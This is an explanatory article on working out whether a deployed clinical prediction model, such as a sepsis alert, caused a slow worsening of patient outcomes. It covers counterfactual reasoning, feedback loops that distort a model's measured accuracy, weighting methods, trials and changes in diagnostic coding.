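# Telling whether a deployed model caused a slow worsening of outcomes

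## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Many hospitals use software that reads a patient's record, estimates the chance of some outcome and shows staff a score or an alert. A *deployed model* is a system of this kind (predictive, diagnostic or generative) in routine use, together with the alerts or advice it gives. Sometimes outcomes worsen over months or years after deployment. More patients die, doctors miss more cancers, or more people return to hospital soon after leaving. Someone then has to work out whether the model is responsible. *Attribution* means estimating how much of the change would not have happened without the model. This is difficult because the hospital's patients, its staff's habits and the way it records events also change while the model is in use.

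### A worked case

A hypothetical hospital admits 1,000 people a month with suspected sepsis, the body's life-threatening response to an infection. It deploys a model that computes a risk score from vital signs and blood tests and alerts the staff when the score is high. At deployment, 10.0% of these patients die within 30 days. Mortality then rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, reaching 11.2% after 24 months. Compared with the old rate, that is half an extra death in the first month, one in the second, and so on up to 12 in the twenty-fourth, for a total of about 150 extra deaths.

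Nobody on the wards would notice this. With about 100 deaths a month, the count varies by roughly ten in either direction by chance alone, so even the last month's excess would not look unusual on its own.

The model could be the cause, if staff have come to wait for an alert that arrives late or not at all. The patients could be sicker than they were two years ago. The ward could be working differently, with fewer nurses at night or a longer wait for a bed. There could also be a *recording change*, which alters the measured outcome but not what happened to patients. For example, a tighter definition of suspected sepsis could leave out the mildest cases. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) sort such changes by whether they arise in the population, in how institutions treat and record patients, or in what a diagnosis means,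 and they warn that the categories overlap.

Several causes can operate at once, and one can trigger another. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) report the view of an expert group that the UK medicines and devices regulator convened. They also use sepsis as an example. Treatment that starts early because of an alert can change the patients' physiology, the tests clinicians order and the relation between test results and diagnosis, all at once. They judge that dividing a decline in a model's performance among such causes is still an open problem.

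The rising mortality in this example is hypothetical, and published evaluations of sepsis alerts are mostly favorable. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, covers four studies of sepsis care, all of which found faster or more complete treatment. In a Thai trial, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. But evaluations often don't measure clinical outcomes in real use; only three of the 11 studies in a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, did so. Hundreds of US hospitals run the updated sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of medical-record software, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that its performance varied widely between institutions. A good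 trial result doesn't show how well a similar alert is working elsewhere two years later.

### Counterfactual, causal effect and confounder

Austin Bradford Hill, the British statistician who pioneered the randomised clinical trial, thought the decisive question was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the bad event occurs. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* treats this as a counterfactual definition of cause, which is now more or less standard in epidemiology. Under this definition, asking about a cause means asking what would have happened if the suspected cause had been different, which nobody observed.

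Potential-outcome notation defines the model's effect precisely. For one patient, let Y(1) be the outcome if the hospital uses the model and Y(0) the outcome if it does not. Each equals 1 if the patient dies within 30 days and 0 if the patient survives. The *causal effect* of the model on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which is −1 if using the model prevents the patient's death, +1 if it causes the death, and 0 if the outcome is the same either way. If the hospital uses the model, it observes only Y(1). The missing Y(0) is the *counterfactual*, the outcome the same patient would have had at the same time without the model.

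For a single patient nobody can recover it. For groups there is more hope, and Greenland and Robins, in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, note that the unit in this notation can be a person, a cohort or a whole population. So let R₁(t) be mortality among the 1,000 patients of month t with the model in use, which the hospital can measure, and R₀(t) what their mortality would have been without it. The effect in month t is

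E(t) = R₁(t) − R₀(t).

In month 24, R₁ is 11.2%. The model's effect is the full 1.2-point rise from the old 10.0% only if R₀(24) is still 10.0%, meaning that mortality would have stayed at that level for two years without the model. A *confounder* is something other than the model that changes the outcome and coincides with the model's introduction or use. An influx of frailer patients after the deployment date is one example, and it is enough to make 10.0% the wrong value for R₀(24).

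A causal diagram helps to show where each influence enters. Draw an arrow from one thing to another if changing the first would change the second. The main chain is

patient's condition → model's score → treatment → outcome → recorded outcome.

The patient's condition has two more arrows, one to treatment, because clinicians examine people as well as reading scores, and one directly to the outcome. Calendar time is outside the chain but has arrows to the model's presence, because there was no model before a certain date, and to the patient mix and staffing, which both affect the outcome. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore mixes the model's effect with the effects of everything else that changed over the two years. A recording change enters at the end of the chain, between what happened to the patient and what the database holds.

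Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, draw much the same chain for a model that predicts readmission to hospital. A prediction can prompt treatment that changes the outcome the model was predicting. Other papers call this a "confounding medical intervention". Feng and colleagues prefer *interfering medical intervention* because, in their diagram, the score affects the outcome only through treatment, so strictly speaking it does not confound the link between treatment and outcome. Since treatment carries the model's effect, an analyst who adjusts for treatment as if it were a nuisance variable would remove much of the effect the hospital wants to measure.

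"With the model" also needs a definition. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates the use of a recommendation from the clinician's decision, and the decision from the treatment the patient receives. A hospital may install a model without using it on every patient, and a clinician whose treatment matches the recommendation might have chosen the same treatment without it. The paper compares several versions of model-guided care with no-model care, in which no recommendation enters the decision. The model-guided versions differ in whether clinicians modify the advice and whether patients get everything the clinicians intended.

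The same software with the same threshold can therefore have a different effect from one year to the next, because the people around it respond differently. The overall rate at which clinicians follow advice may not change when this happens. Yang and colleagues point out that this rate can be the same whether clinicians override the advice mostly for high-risk patients or mostly for low-risk patients, even though the consequences differ.

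### Accuracy, net effect and trend

Someone who asks whether the sepsis model "still works" may be asking whether it is still accurate, whether using it now helps or harms patients, or whether it caused the rise in deaths. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

Whether the model helps or harms now depends on the sign of E(24). Whether it caused the trend depends on how E has moved since deployment:

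R₁(24) − R₁(0) = [R₀(24) − R₀(0)] + [E(24) − E(0)].

In words, the observed rise of 1.2 points is the rise that would have happened anyway plus the change in the model's effect. Here are five invented histories, all of which give the same climb from 10.0% to 11.2%:

| History | Mortality without the model, start → month 24 | Effect of the model, start → month 24 | Using it in month 24 | Part of the 1.2-point rise due to the model |
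|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients, model makes no difference | 10.0% → 11.2% | 0 → 0 | neither helps nor harms | none |
| Growing harm | 10.0% → 10.0% | 0 → +1.2 | harms | all |
| Some of each | 10.0% → 10.6% | 0 → +0.6 | harms | half |
| Fading benefit | 12.0% → 12.0% | −2.0 → −0.8 | helps | all |
| Constant harm, sicker patients | 9.0% → 10.2% | +1.0 → +1.0 | harms | none |

In the fading-benefit case, the model accounts for the entire rise in deaths, yet switching it off in month 24 would lead to eight more deaths a month, assuming staff went back to working as they did before deployment. In the constant-harm case, the model causes ten deaths a month but does not contribute to the trend. Records from before deployment would help identify these two cases, because each requires a sudden change in mortality on the deployment date. Those records would not distinguish the other three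 cases from one another.

A model can predict accurately and still worsen outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only patients with good predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

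In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow tumours survive six months, whether or not they are treated. Among patients with fast tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 25% without it. Before the model, everyone got radiotherapy and the gap between the groups was 20 points. After deployment, patients with fast tumours no longer get it, and the gap is 35 points. The model therefore separates long survivors from short ones better than it did before, even though its use has lowered survival among patients with fast tumours. If survival then declines for two more years because referrals arrive later, the model did not cause that further decline.

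A model's accuracy can also appear to drop because the model is helping patients. If a sepsis alert brings early antibiotics to high-risk patients who would otherwise have gone without, more of them live, and the model appears less accurate. The proofs in van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Their simulations produced harmful models with good accuracy under quite ordinary treatment effects too. Simulations cannot show how often real hospitals have such models.

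### Why slow harm is harder to attribute than sudden harm

In March 1974 Cincinnati Bell began charging 20 cents for a call to local directory assistance, and the number of calls dropped at once. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Quasi-Experiments*, consider other explanations and find hardly any that could have produced so large a drop at that moment.

Shadish and colleagues contrast it with the health warning that US law required on alcohol containers from November 1989. Among pregnant women at a Detroit clinic, researchers found that drinking began to fall a little faster about seven months later. Some delay made sense, because shops had old bottles to sell first. But there was no particular reason to expect a delay of seven months, and drinking had apparently been falling already. Shadish and colleagues observe that more rival interpretations become plausible as the wait between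 a cause and the first visible sign of its effect grows.

The sepsis hospital has the second kind of problem, because its series has no break to match against a date. In 24 months the hospital may upgrade its record system, adopt a new guideline, lose experienced nurses and go through two bad winters, and any of these could have caused the worsening.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a sudden change in one model and a slow change in another, both at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The first model predicted suicide risk, and the researchers tracked how many patients it flagged for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. The monthly median was 19 for about a year, then jumped to 136 in February 2021. The explanation was easy to find. The hospital had started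 running the model on a much broader population, and among the original patients the figure was still only 22. The second model predicted readmissions and showed no jump, but in the last year of data, actual readmissions seemed to drift down relative to predicted ones. The hospital could have been getting better at preventing readmissions, or the model could have been getting worse at predicting them, and the ratio alone was not enough to determine which.

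The cause is even harder to identify when the effect grows over time. If a model does constant harm from its first day, an analyst can compare the weeks just before and after deployment, when little else has had time to change. An effect that starts near zero won't show up in those weeks. Of the 150 extra deaths in the worked case, 111 fall in the second year, when the record from before deployment is oldest and is the poorest guide to what would have happened without the model. Shadish and colleagues say that, in their experience, effects that grow over time are rare. But their examples are mostly laws, charges and campaigns, and a deployed model can get worse with age in several ways.

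### How a model's effect can worsen

**Stale inputs** arise when medicine changes but the model does not. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more case among the 11 patients with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without.

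Not every fall in accuracy means this, however. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death. Its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome, fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over four years. Many inputs had shifted, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the decline. The outcome also became rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0% of patients, which explains most of the decline. The score flags the top tenth of patients whatever their absolute risk, and it caught about 48% of cases at both ends of the period, so the PPV had to fall by about a fifth even if the model ranked patients as well as before.

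*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews studies reporting that staff act on fewer alerts as the notifications repeat. A clinician who ignores every alert gives roughly the care that patients would have had without the model, so the usual result is that the model's benefit fades. Mortality should not rise much above what it would have been without the model unless the alerts also waste time or have replaced an older check.

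**Over-reliance** has no such limit. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI advice cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk specific to sepsis. Some models give a low risk score simply because the patient has had few tests. The low score reassures the clinician, who puts off further tests, and the score stays low. If staff trust the model more each month, the harm grows even though the software hasn't changed.

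**Lost skill** is the decline in people's own ability at a task that may follow long reliance on a model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin judge this effect poorly quantified, and the best-known case, in colonoscopy, is disputed. The effect would also complicate the counterfactual, because a hospital that had never deployed the model would differ from the same hospital switching it off today, after its staff had lost practice. An analyst who compares patients with and without the alert in the same month, under the same staff, would miss that loss.

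**Silent software faults.** *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that failures in hospital alert systems are widespread and often last a long time. Common causes included software upgrades, changed codes and data fields, and accidentally disabled rules. Alerts that fail to fire are especially hard to detect because staff see nothing. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the paper, most of the chief medical informatics officers surveyed reported at least one malfunction in their health systems in the previous 12 months. A single fault should show up as a step in the data, but several small, unrepaired faults can together look like a slope.

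Some of these routes start from events that are also rival explanations. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), from the Mayo Clinic, lists new clinical recommendations, altered workflows, software releases and policy changes among the causes of alert malfunctions. A new sepsis guideline might therefore break the alert as well as raise recorded mortality directly, and the 150 deaths could not then be cleanly divided between the guideline and the model.

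## How a model distorts its own accuracy record

A hospital would normally check whether a deployed model has gone wrong by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. This works for weather forecasts because a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain, but staff act on medical predictions, and their actions change the outcomes used to grade the model. An alert can be recorded as a false alarm when it saved the patient, or as a correct prediction when it led to harm.

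### How a prevented event becomes an error

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours. A patient gets a high score, the clinician responds by giving fluids and hydrocortisone straight away, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. Months later, an analyst auditing the model finds a high score with no event after it and counts a false positive, just as they would for a high-scoring patient who was never in danger.

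Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 40% of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Suppose also that treatment halves this risk and that staff treat only a random subset of the flagged patients.

| Share of flagged patients treated | Untreated patients who deteriorate | Treated patients who deteriorate | Total | Observed PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 of 1,000 | – | 400 | 40% |
| 20% | 320 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 360 | 36% |
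| 80% | 80 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 240 | 24% |

The model is the same in every row. It flags the same patients, and 40% of them would still deteriorate if nobody treated them. But when staff treat 80% of them instead of 20%, the observed PPV drops from 36% to 24%, and 120 fewer patients deteriorate. In general, if p is the untreated risk among flagged patients, q the share whom staff treat and r the fraction of the risk that treatment removes,

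observed PPV = p(1 − qr).

The model's *sensitivity*, the share of all events that it flags in advance, also falls. Suppose the hospital has another 9,000 patients whom the model does not flag, and 100 of them deteriorate. Without treatment, the model would flag 400 of 500 events, or 80%. When staff treat 80% of the flagged patients, it flags 240 of 340, or 71%, although it misses the same 100 patients as before.

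A low PPV isn't evidence of success either, because the model may have decayed. If only 26.7% of flagged patients would deteriorate untreated, and staff treated 20% of all flagged patients, the observed PPV would also be 24%. To tell the two cases apart, the hospital needs to know how many flagged patients staff treated and how well the treatment works. For this reason, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice; a model that looks inaccurate may be working if they follow it closely.

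Lenert, Matheny and Walsh pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They also doubt that refitting the model to newer data is always the right response. Suppose the hospital alerts staff when the predicted risk is 30% or more. A model refitted to the data in the last row of the table would put these patients' risk at 24% and stop flagging them. If staff then stopped treating them, the number who deteriorate would rise from 240 back to 400. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues argued the same year that only explicit causal reasoning can prevent models from becoming victims of their own success.

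A hospital might also switch the model off. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how far a good model's measured accuracy could fall in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published model built on hospital records and looked for patients it had flagged but who had received no intervention. With a set probability, they changed each patient's record to show an intervention. If that patient had gone on to have the adverse event, they erased the event, again with a set probability. They then measured the model's *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who has the event gets a higher score than one who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

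The model's true AUC was 0.86. As interventions became more frequent and more effective, the observed AUC fell as low as 0.24, far worse than chance. At that extreme, treatment has prevented most events among high-scoring patients, so the remaining events occur mainly among low-scoring patients. Real treatments do not always work, so a deployed model's observed AUC should not fall that far. Ansari and colleagues, who had presented these results in an earlier paper in 2025, are mainly worried that a hospital could treat the apparent decay as real and update or abandon an effective model, harming its patients. They give no example of a hospital that has done so.

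### When a prediction makes itself come true

The hypothetical cancer centre in the previous section has the opposite problem. Its model looked more accurate because the centre withdrew radiotherapy from the patients who benefited from it. If the fast-tumour and slow-tumour groups are the same size, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old treatment policy. In their setting the model changes treatment for only one of two groups. A rise in AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened, which happens if the group with the better prognosis has improved or if the other group has got worse. Which of these happened depends on whom the hospital treated before:

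| Whom staff treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre fits the first row, and an alert that introduces a new treatment for high-risk patients fits the last row, where a falling AUC is a good sign.

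The table is reliable only in the very simple setting that Van Amsterdam and colleagues use in their proofs, and only if the mix of patients has not changed. A changing patient mix is a possible cause of a slow worsening, so an analyst cannot simply assume that the mix stayed the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to work out afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital deployed it without proper testing. They don't recommend it for routine monitoring.

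They also prove a result about *calibration*. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that 40% of the patients it gives a 40% risk go on to have the event. In the same setting, a model that was calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if nobody's treatment changed, or if it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Among the 1,000 flagged patients, the model predicts 40% and the hospital observes 24%, and the 16-point gap is the benefit of treating them.

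Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Only patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival are eligible. Trained on data from 2015–20, the model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO, and this patient and others like them die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%. Even if ECMO has since improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will not show it.

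Harm can also lower a model's accuracy. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimated the risk of death for patients in hospital with pneumonia, so that those at low risk could be treated at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk because in the past they had often received effective intensive care in hospital. If doctors had sent them home because of this score, the patients would probably have done worse than predicted. The model's accuracy would then have fallen because of harm, whereas in the sepsis example it falls because of benefit.

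### Weighting by the chance of treatment

For a model that prompts treatment, the relevant measure of accuracy is the share of flagged patients who would deteriorate without treatment, which is 40% here. This share is easy to estimate when treatment is random among flagged patients. In the last row of the first table, staff treated 80% of flagged patients, so each had a 20% chance of going untreated. Each of the 200 untreated patients therefore represents 1/0.2 = 5 flagged patients. Of those 200, 80 deteriorated, and multiplying both numbers by five gives 400 out of 1,000, or 40%.

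This is *inverse probability weighting*: the analyst counts each untreated patient in proportion to one over that patient's chance of going untreated. Here the weights are all equal, so the plain rate among untreated patients, 80 out of 200, gives the same answer. The weights make a difference when staff treat some kinds of patient more often than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 flagged patients are severely ill and staff treat more of those:

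| Group | Flagged | Risk if untreated | Share treated | Untreated patients | Of these, deteriorate | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 60% | 90% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Milder | 500 | 20% | 70% | 150 | 30 | 3⅓ | 100 |

Only 60 of the 200 untreated patients (30%) deteriorate, because most of them are the milder cases. The weighted count is 400 of 1,000, which is again 40%.

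The example also shows why a hospital cannot simply leave treated patients out of the evaluation. If staff had treated 20% of each group a year earlier, the rate among untreated patients would have been 40% then and 30% now. The model would appear to have decayed even though only the staff's treatment habits had changed. Jean Feng and five co-authors warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) that monitoring only untreated patients can cause more false alarms, and propose control charts that adjust for treatment.

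Outside the random case, weighting needs two assumptions. The first, *exchangeability*, is that among patients with similar records, those who were treated would have had the same risk without treatment as those who weren't. This fails if clinicians act on something missing from the record, such as how ill a patient looks. If the record in the example above didn't separate severe from milder cases, the analyst would see 1,000 similar patients, of whom staff treated 80%, give every untreated patient a weight of five and arrive at 30%. The analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because nobody knows how the treated patients would have done without treatment. Ansari and colleagues accept that the assumption can't be tested.

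The second assumption, *positivity*, is that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If staff treat all the severe cases, there are no untreated ones to weight. Having only a few is nearly as bad. If staff treat 99% of the 500 severe cases, each of the remaining five patients stands for 100, so one more or one fewer deterioration among them moves the estimated PPV by ten points.

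The more staff trust a model and follow its alerts, the fewer flagged patients go untreated, which undermines positivity. The flagged patients who do go untreated are likely to be unusual, such as people who refused treatment or were already dying, so exchangeability also becomes less plausible. Many hospitals assign treatment by a fixed rule. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) gives the example of hospitals that offer extra support to every patient who scores above 10 on the LACE index, a simple readmission score. Weighting is impossible under such a rule, because no patient above the threshold is left untreated. Rodemann, Fischer Abaigar and colleagues (2026) derive a general trade-off of this kind, in which the more a model affects the data, the less it can learn from them.

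Both assumptions can fail in the same dataset. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) considered weighting to test a model of risk under continued treatment, but the data supported neither assumption. Its main checks instead relied on the model's own estimates of the treatment effect being correct, so they are partly circular.

### Other remedies and their costs

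Lenert and colleagues propose building the treatment into the prediction model. The simplest version adds "treated or not" to the list of predictors, but this can give badly wrong results. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate the problem with PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model developed on data from more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. The medication is very unlikely to be raising her risk. Doctors prescribe it to people who have had high blood pressure, a history the model does not include. Ansari and colleagues point out that an analyst who used such a model to correct an accuracy record would adjust the figures in the wrong direction.

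Their alternative is to estimate the treatment's causal effect separately and use it to put the prevented events back:

PPV without the model = observed PPV − (model's effect on the overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged).

In the running example, the model flags 1,000 of 10,000 patients, or 10%. If nobody received the treatment before deployment and staff now treat 800 of the flagged patients, lowering each one's risk by 20 points, the model has prevented 160 events. Its effect on the overall event rate is −1.6 points. Dividing by the flagged share, 0.1, gives an effect of −16 points among flagged patients. Their observed event rate is 24%, so without the model it would have been 24% + 16 points = 40%.

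The correction depends on the estimate of the treatment effect, and a constant error in that estimate can produce a false trend. Suppose the analyst believes treatment lowers the risk by 15 points, when it actually lowers it by 20. While staff treat 20% of flagged patients, the corrected PPV is 39%, which is nearly right. When they treat 80%, it is 36%. The PPV appears to have fallen by three points, although the model has not changed. The error largely disappears if the model changes who gets treated but not how many, as with transfers to an intensive care unit that is always full.

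Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. When the share of patients receiving the intervention rose by 16 points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% and the uncorrected PPV by about 65%, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The method assumes a yes-or-no outcome, one prediction per patient and a model that affects care only through its alerts. It therefore doesn't apply to a sepsis model that updates its score every hour, or to a model that causes harm because staff are reassured when it doesn't alert.

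A randomised trial of the treatment avoids these assumptions, because chance decides who gets it. The control group then shows directly how well the model predicts untreated outcomes. Chen and colleagues used a trial at the University of Michigan's hospitals that assigned 1,518 discharged patients either to receive a follow-up phone call or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer readmission model from Epic predicted better than the LACE index. But the standard analysis ignores the 58% of patients who were assigned to receive calls.

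Chen and colleagues found a way to use the patients who received calls. They use the control group to estimate each patient's chance of readmission without a call. A patient who received a call and had a 30% chance then counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of a patient who stayed out of hospital. They make a second estimate by taking what happened to the patients who received calls and removing the estimated effect of the call. They average the two estimates and combine the result with the figure from the control group. Their method needed 200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that the Epic model was better, while the standard analysis needed more than 1,000. Averaging the two groups' results without correction needed close to 500, but that method is biased, and in another test, on antibiotic resistance, it ranked models less accurately than the control group alone did.

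The saving depends on how well the analyst can estimate those individual chances, and the hospital still has to run a trial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, notes that a trial typically lasts a year or more, by which time the model may be out of date. A sepsis trial running in 2016, when international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, would have had its outcome redefined partway through. Following a slow decline would require repeated trials or a permanent control group. A hospital could create a control group by randomly hiding alerts, though Ansari and colleagues worry that this puts patients at risk once clinicians rely on the alerts.

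The trial in Michigan measured how well two models predict readmission, but it could not show whether using either one helps patients. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives some randomly chosen clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients.

A hospital may also want to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose testing this before deployment by assigning predictions by coin toss. If patients labelled "high risk" at random fare differently from patients labelled "low risk" at random, the label itself must be changing what happens to them. They also work out how many patients the test needs. If a₀ and a₁ are the event rates under the two labels, the minimum number in each group is

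N = 3.841 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²] ÷ [2(a₀ − a₁)²],

where 3.841 is the cut-off for a chi-squared test at the 5% level. Take patients like the 1,000 in the running example, and suppose staff treat only those labelled high-risk. If they treat 80% of them, the event rates are 40% and 24%, and the test needs about 65 patients per group. If they treat 20%, the rates are 40% and 36%, and it needs about 1,130. These are bare minimums. At this size the expected difference only just reaches the cut-off, so about half of all such tests would miss a real effect. The usual standard, an 80% chance of detection, takes roughly twice as many patients.

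Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with a given number of patients. In medicine that number may have to be small, because the test falsely labels some seriously ill patients "low risk". They suggest that where the effect is subtle and testing would be unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model unless the feedback can be detected another way.

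The researchers knew of no dataset collected to study this kind of feedback, so they tried the method on records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random positions on the page. Position appeared to affect clicks in the men's data, but the effect was tiny. Even with samples of 100,000, the test detected it only about half the time.

The method also assumes that outcomes arrive promptly and the hospital records them correctly. Because it compares averages, it can miss feedback that helps some patients and harms others to the same extent.

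## Changes in patients, workflow and coding that look like harm

Sepsis mortality at the hospital in the worked case could rise from 10.0% to 11.2% without any extra deaths. Suppose 1,000 patients a month meet the definition of suspected sepsis and 100 of them die. A new rule then excludes 107 mildly ill patients, all of whom survive. The hospital now records 100 deaths among 893 patients, which is 11.2%.

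If staff adopt the rule all at once, the rate jumps. If they adopt it gradually, leaving out four or five more patients each month than the month before, the rate takes two years to reach 11.2% and looks just like the slow worsening in the worked case. Counting deaths distinguishes the two, because the count stays at 100 a month under the new rule, whereas a real worsening would add about 150 deaths to the 2,400 expected over two years. That is about three times the variation expected by chance, so the increase would be detectable in the two-year total but not in any single month.

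### Coding

Researchers often identify patients by the diagnosis codes on hospital bills, known in the US as claims. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) tested how reliable these codes are over time. They counted sepsis cases in two ways across 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. One count used the billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. The other used clinical data: a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics, and signs of a failing organ at about the same time.

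| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital stays with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Sepsis patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Sepsis patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% (not significant) |

Sepsis appeared to become 63% more common and 30% less deadly over five years when measured by diagnosis codes. Rhee and colleagues think this was probably because hospitals were getting better at recognising and coding sepsis, including milder cases. Among patients who met the clinical definition, the share with an explicit sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, an earlier paper on the same problem, points to growing awareness of sepsis and to payments that reward hospitals for coding more serious illness.

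The clinical definition is also imperfect. In a physician review of 510 patient records, it identified about 70% of true sepsis cases, compared with 32% for the codes, but about 30% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. It is better than the codes for following a trend because its criteria stay the same every year.

A hospital that deployed a sepsis model in 2009 and tracked its results through billing codes would have seen mortality fall steeply, and might have credited the model. Codes can also drift the other way. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that from 2009 to 2018, sepsis became 2.8% more common each year according to clinical data, but 4.0% less common each year according to explicit codes. The problem also affects the models themselves, since the original Epic sepsis model was built on a billing-code definition of sepsis.

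In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and ran them on stored data from later years. Discharge codes defined sepsis and delirium, while laboratory-based criteria defined kidney injury. Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models at one hospital, and slightly for the sepsis model at the other. The kidney model stayed calibrated at both. Kidney injury was also much more common, so the researchers repeated the test with fewer patients and a lower rate of injury, and the kidney model still showed no shift. They suspect that changes in how codes were used explain the difference, but they did not test this directly.

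Codes also enter through risk adjustment, which is meant to make a fair comparison between groups of patients who are not equally ill. A common method is

adjusted rate = overall average rate × (actual rate ÷ predicted rate),

where the predicted rate depends on the patients' age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Suppose the average readmission rate is 20%, and so are the actual and predicted rates. If hospitals start listing more diagnoses for the same patients and the predicted rate rises to 21%, the adjusted rate falls to 19.0%, although just as many patients return.

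Something like this happened in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. A law passed in March 2010 set up a programme to penalise hospitals with too many readmissions, with penalties starting in October 2012. Risk-adjusted readmissions fell quickly between those dates, and many studies credited the programme. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of the fall to a change in the electronic claim form. Until 2011, the form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses, and the new version had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of hospital stays listed nine or ten diagnoses, and two months later 70% listed eleven or more.

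Ody and colleagues recalculated the patients' risk using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. After the law passed, the decline sped up by 1.04 percentage points per year when they used all the codes, but by 0.54 points, or 48% less, when they used nine. The risk scores that the old form would have produced can't be known exactly, but the cap should come close because hospitals listed the diagnoses that mattered most for risk near the top both before and after the change.

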